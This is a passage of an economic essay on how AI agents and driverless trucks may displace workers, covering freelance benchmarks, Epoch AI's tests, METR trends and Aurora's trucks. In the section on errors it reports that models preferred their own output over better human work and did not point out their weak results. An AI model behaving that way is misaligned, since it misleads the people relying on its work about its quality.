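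The Remote Labor Index tests something closer to a job. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Thirteen months later Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 per cent.

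An agent can take work from people even if it fails more often than it succeeds. Suppose a client has 100 projects and would pay a freelancer $200 for each. Mowshowitz gives Fable 5.2's price as $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) that it reads and $40 per million that it writes, so an attempt that reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 costs $24. If checking each result costs another $30, the client spends $5,400 on attempts and checks, then $11,800 on freelancers for the 59 projects the agent fails. The total is $17,200, compared with $20,000 for using only freelancers, and the freelancers lose 41 projects.

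If checking cost more than $58 a project, the client would be better off hiring the freelancer from the start. So freelancers are safer where bad work is hard to recognise than where a client can see at a glance whether a logo looks right or a program runs.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models scored 65 per cent on average against the standard Epoch expects of its staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported 82 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 65 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models in the second test met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

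These scores are compatible with the much faster progress in METR's figures. An employee's work has to be good enough in every respect, so a model can meet most of the requirements of each task and still complete none of the tasks. For now, Epoch's researchers are therefore closer to the driver than the horse. But if models meet the remaining requirements on many tasks at about the same time, the change could be as abrupt as Jones describes.

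### Errors and speed

People can usually predict how older tools will go wrong or trace the mistake afterwards, but AI's weaknesses are harder to foresee. Epoch's researchers found that models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings and chose their own output over better human work. A user therefore cannot rely on the model to point out its weak results.

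Errors of this kind keep people in work as checkers. Checking takes expertise, so it favours experienced workers, which fits the early evidence that newcomers have been the ones to lose jobs. But checking needs fewer people than the original work, and each improvement in accuracy leaves fewer errors to catch.

Workers also have less time to adjust than they had with earlier tools. An insurance analyst who learned VisiCalc in 1980 could use much the same skills on Excel years later. If the current trend holds, METR's time horizon will double nearly seven times during a two-year course that starts today, making the horizon about a hundred times as long. The trend may slow, but anyone choosing a course has to guess which tasks will still need a person when it ends.

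AI now helps to build better AI, which no truck or spreadsheet did for its successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much this speeds up progress. According to Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

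### Driverless trucks

Some trucks no longer need a driver. In December 2016 the White House estimated in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million American jobs. In 2017 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, estimated that driverless trucks could reduce the demand for drivers in the United States and Europe by 50 to 70 per cent by 2030.

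The economists Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco argued in *Truck-Driving Jobs* (2020) that such forecasts were too high. Besides driving, truck drivers load and secure freight, inspect the truck and deal with customers. Gittleman and Monaco also expected long-distance driving to be much easier to automate than local deliveries, and only some drivers do long-distance work.

Self-driving trucks arrived much later than forecasters had expected. In *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, Paxton (2026) describes the industry of the early 2020s as a graveyard of failed start-ups. In *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?*, Fong (2026) writes that trucks lagged behind driverless taxis because they cross state lines and so meet different rules, and because a heavy truck that fails at motorway speed can cause a disaster.

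In autumn 2025 Aurora, one of the leading companies, had five driverless trucks, which had covered more than 100,000 miles, according to Trucking Dive. By June 2026 the total was 440,000 miles. Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) shows that its earlier trucks carried an observer because a partner had asked for one. In July Aurora (2026) announced a second fleet with nobody behind the wheel and said that customers had already taken up the 200 trucks it planned to have running by the end of the year. Its rival Kodiak was also aiming to start driverless long-haul services by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026), and *Kodiak announces historic order for driverless trucks* (Guthrie, 2026) reports a large order in October.

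Gittleman and Monaco have so far been right about where the change would begin. *The Most Polite Trucker in America Is a Driverless 18-Wheeler* (Fung, 2026) describes Aurora's trucks on the 240 miles of motorway between Dallas and Houston. Another route covers 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso, which takes about 11 hours at an average of 55 miles an hour. A driver has to stop and rest after 11 hours at the wheel, but a driverless truck can keep going.

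Drivers' other tasks may protect their jobs less than Gittleman and Monaco's argument suggests. When a truck stopped on the hard shoulder, the driver had to put warning triangles on the road behind it. One company called this rule the only thing that kept trucks from being truly driverless. The Department of Transportation recently allowed warning lights on the cab instead, so the task disappeared without being automated. Depot staff can load and inspect trucks, and a person in an office can help one that gets stuck. That work will still employ people, but one person can serve many trucks.

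Drivers, unlike horses, have tried to use the law to protect their jobs. California began to allow tests of driverless trucks in 2026, and the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the state gave its first permits to Aurora and Kodiak a few days later. Fong thinks driverless trucks are spreading slowly enough for drivers to organise in the meantime. Drivers are also scarce, mainly because the government has cracked down on licences for foreign nationals and on drivers with poor English. The shortage has raised their pay, which makes driverless trucks more attractive to hauliers, but it also means that the first ones will mostly fill jobs that firms cannot staff.

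If each driverless truck does the work of two drivers because it does not need to rest, 200 of them replace only 400 of the country's roughly 3.5 million truck drivers of all kinds. Between 1910 and 1920 the number of registered American trucks grew about 110-fold. At that pace there would be 22,000 driverless trucks by the end of 2036, enough to replace little more than 1 per cent of drivers. After another decade at the same pace there would be 2.4 million, more than enough to replace them all. A driver who is 50 now would probably have retired by the end of 2046, but one who qualifies at 21 in 2027 would be 40.
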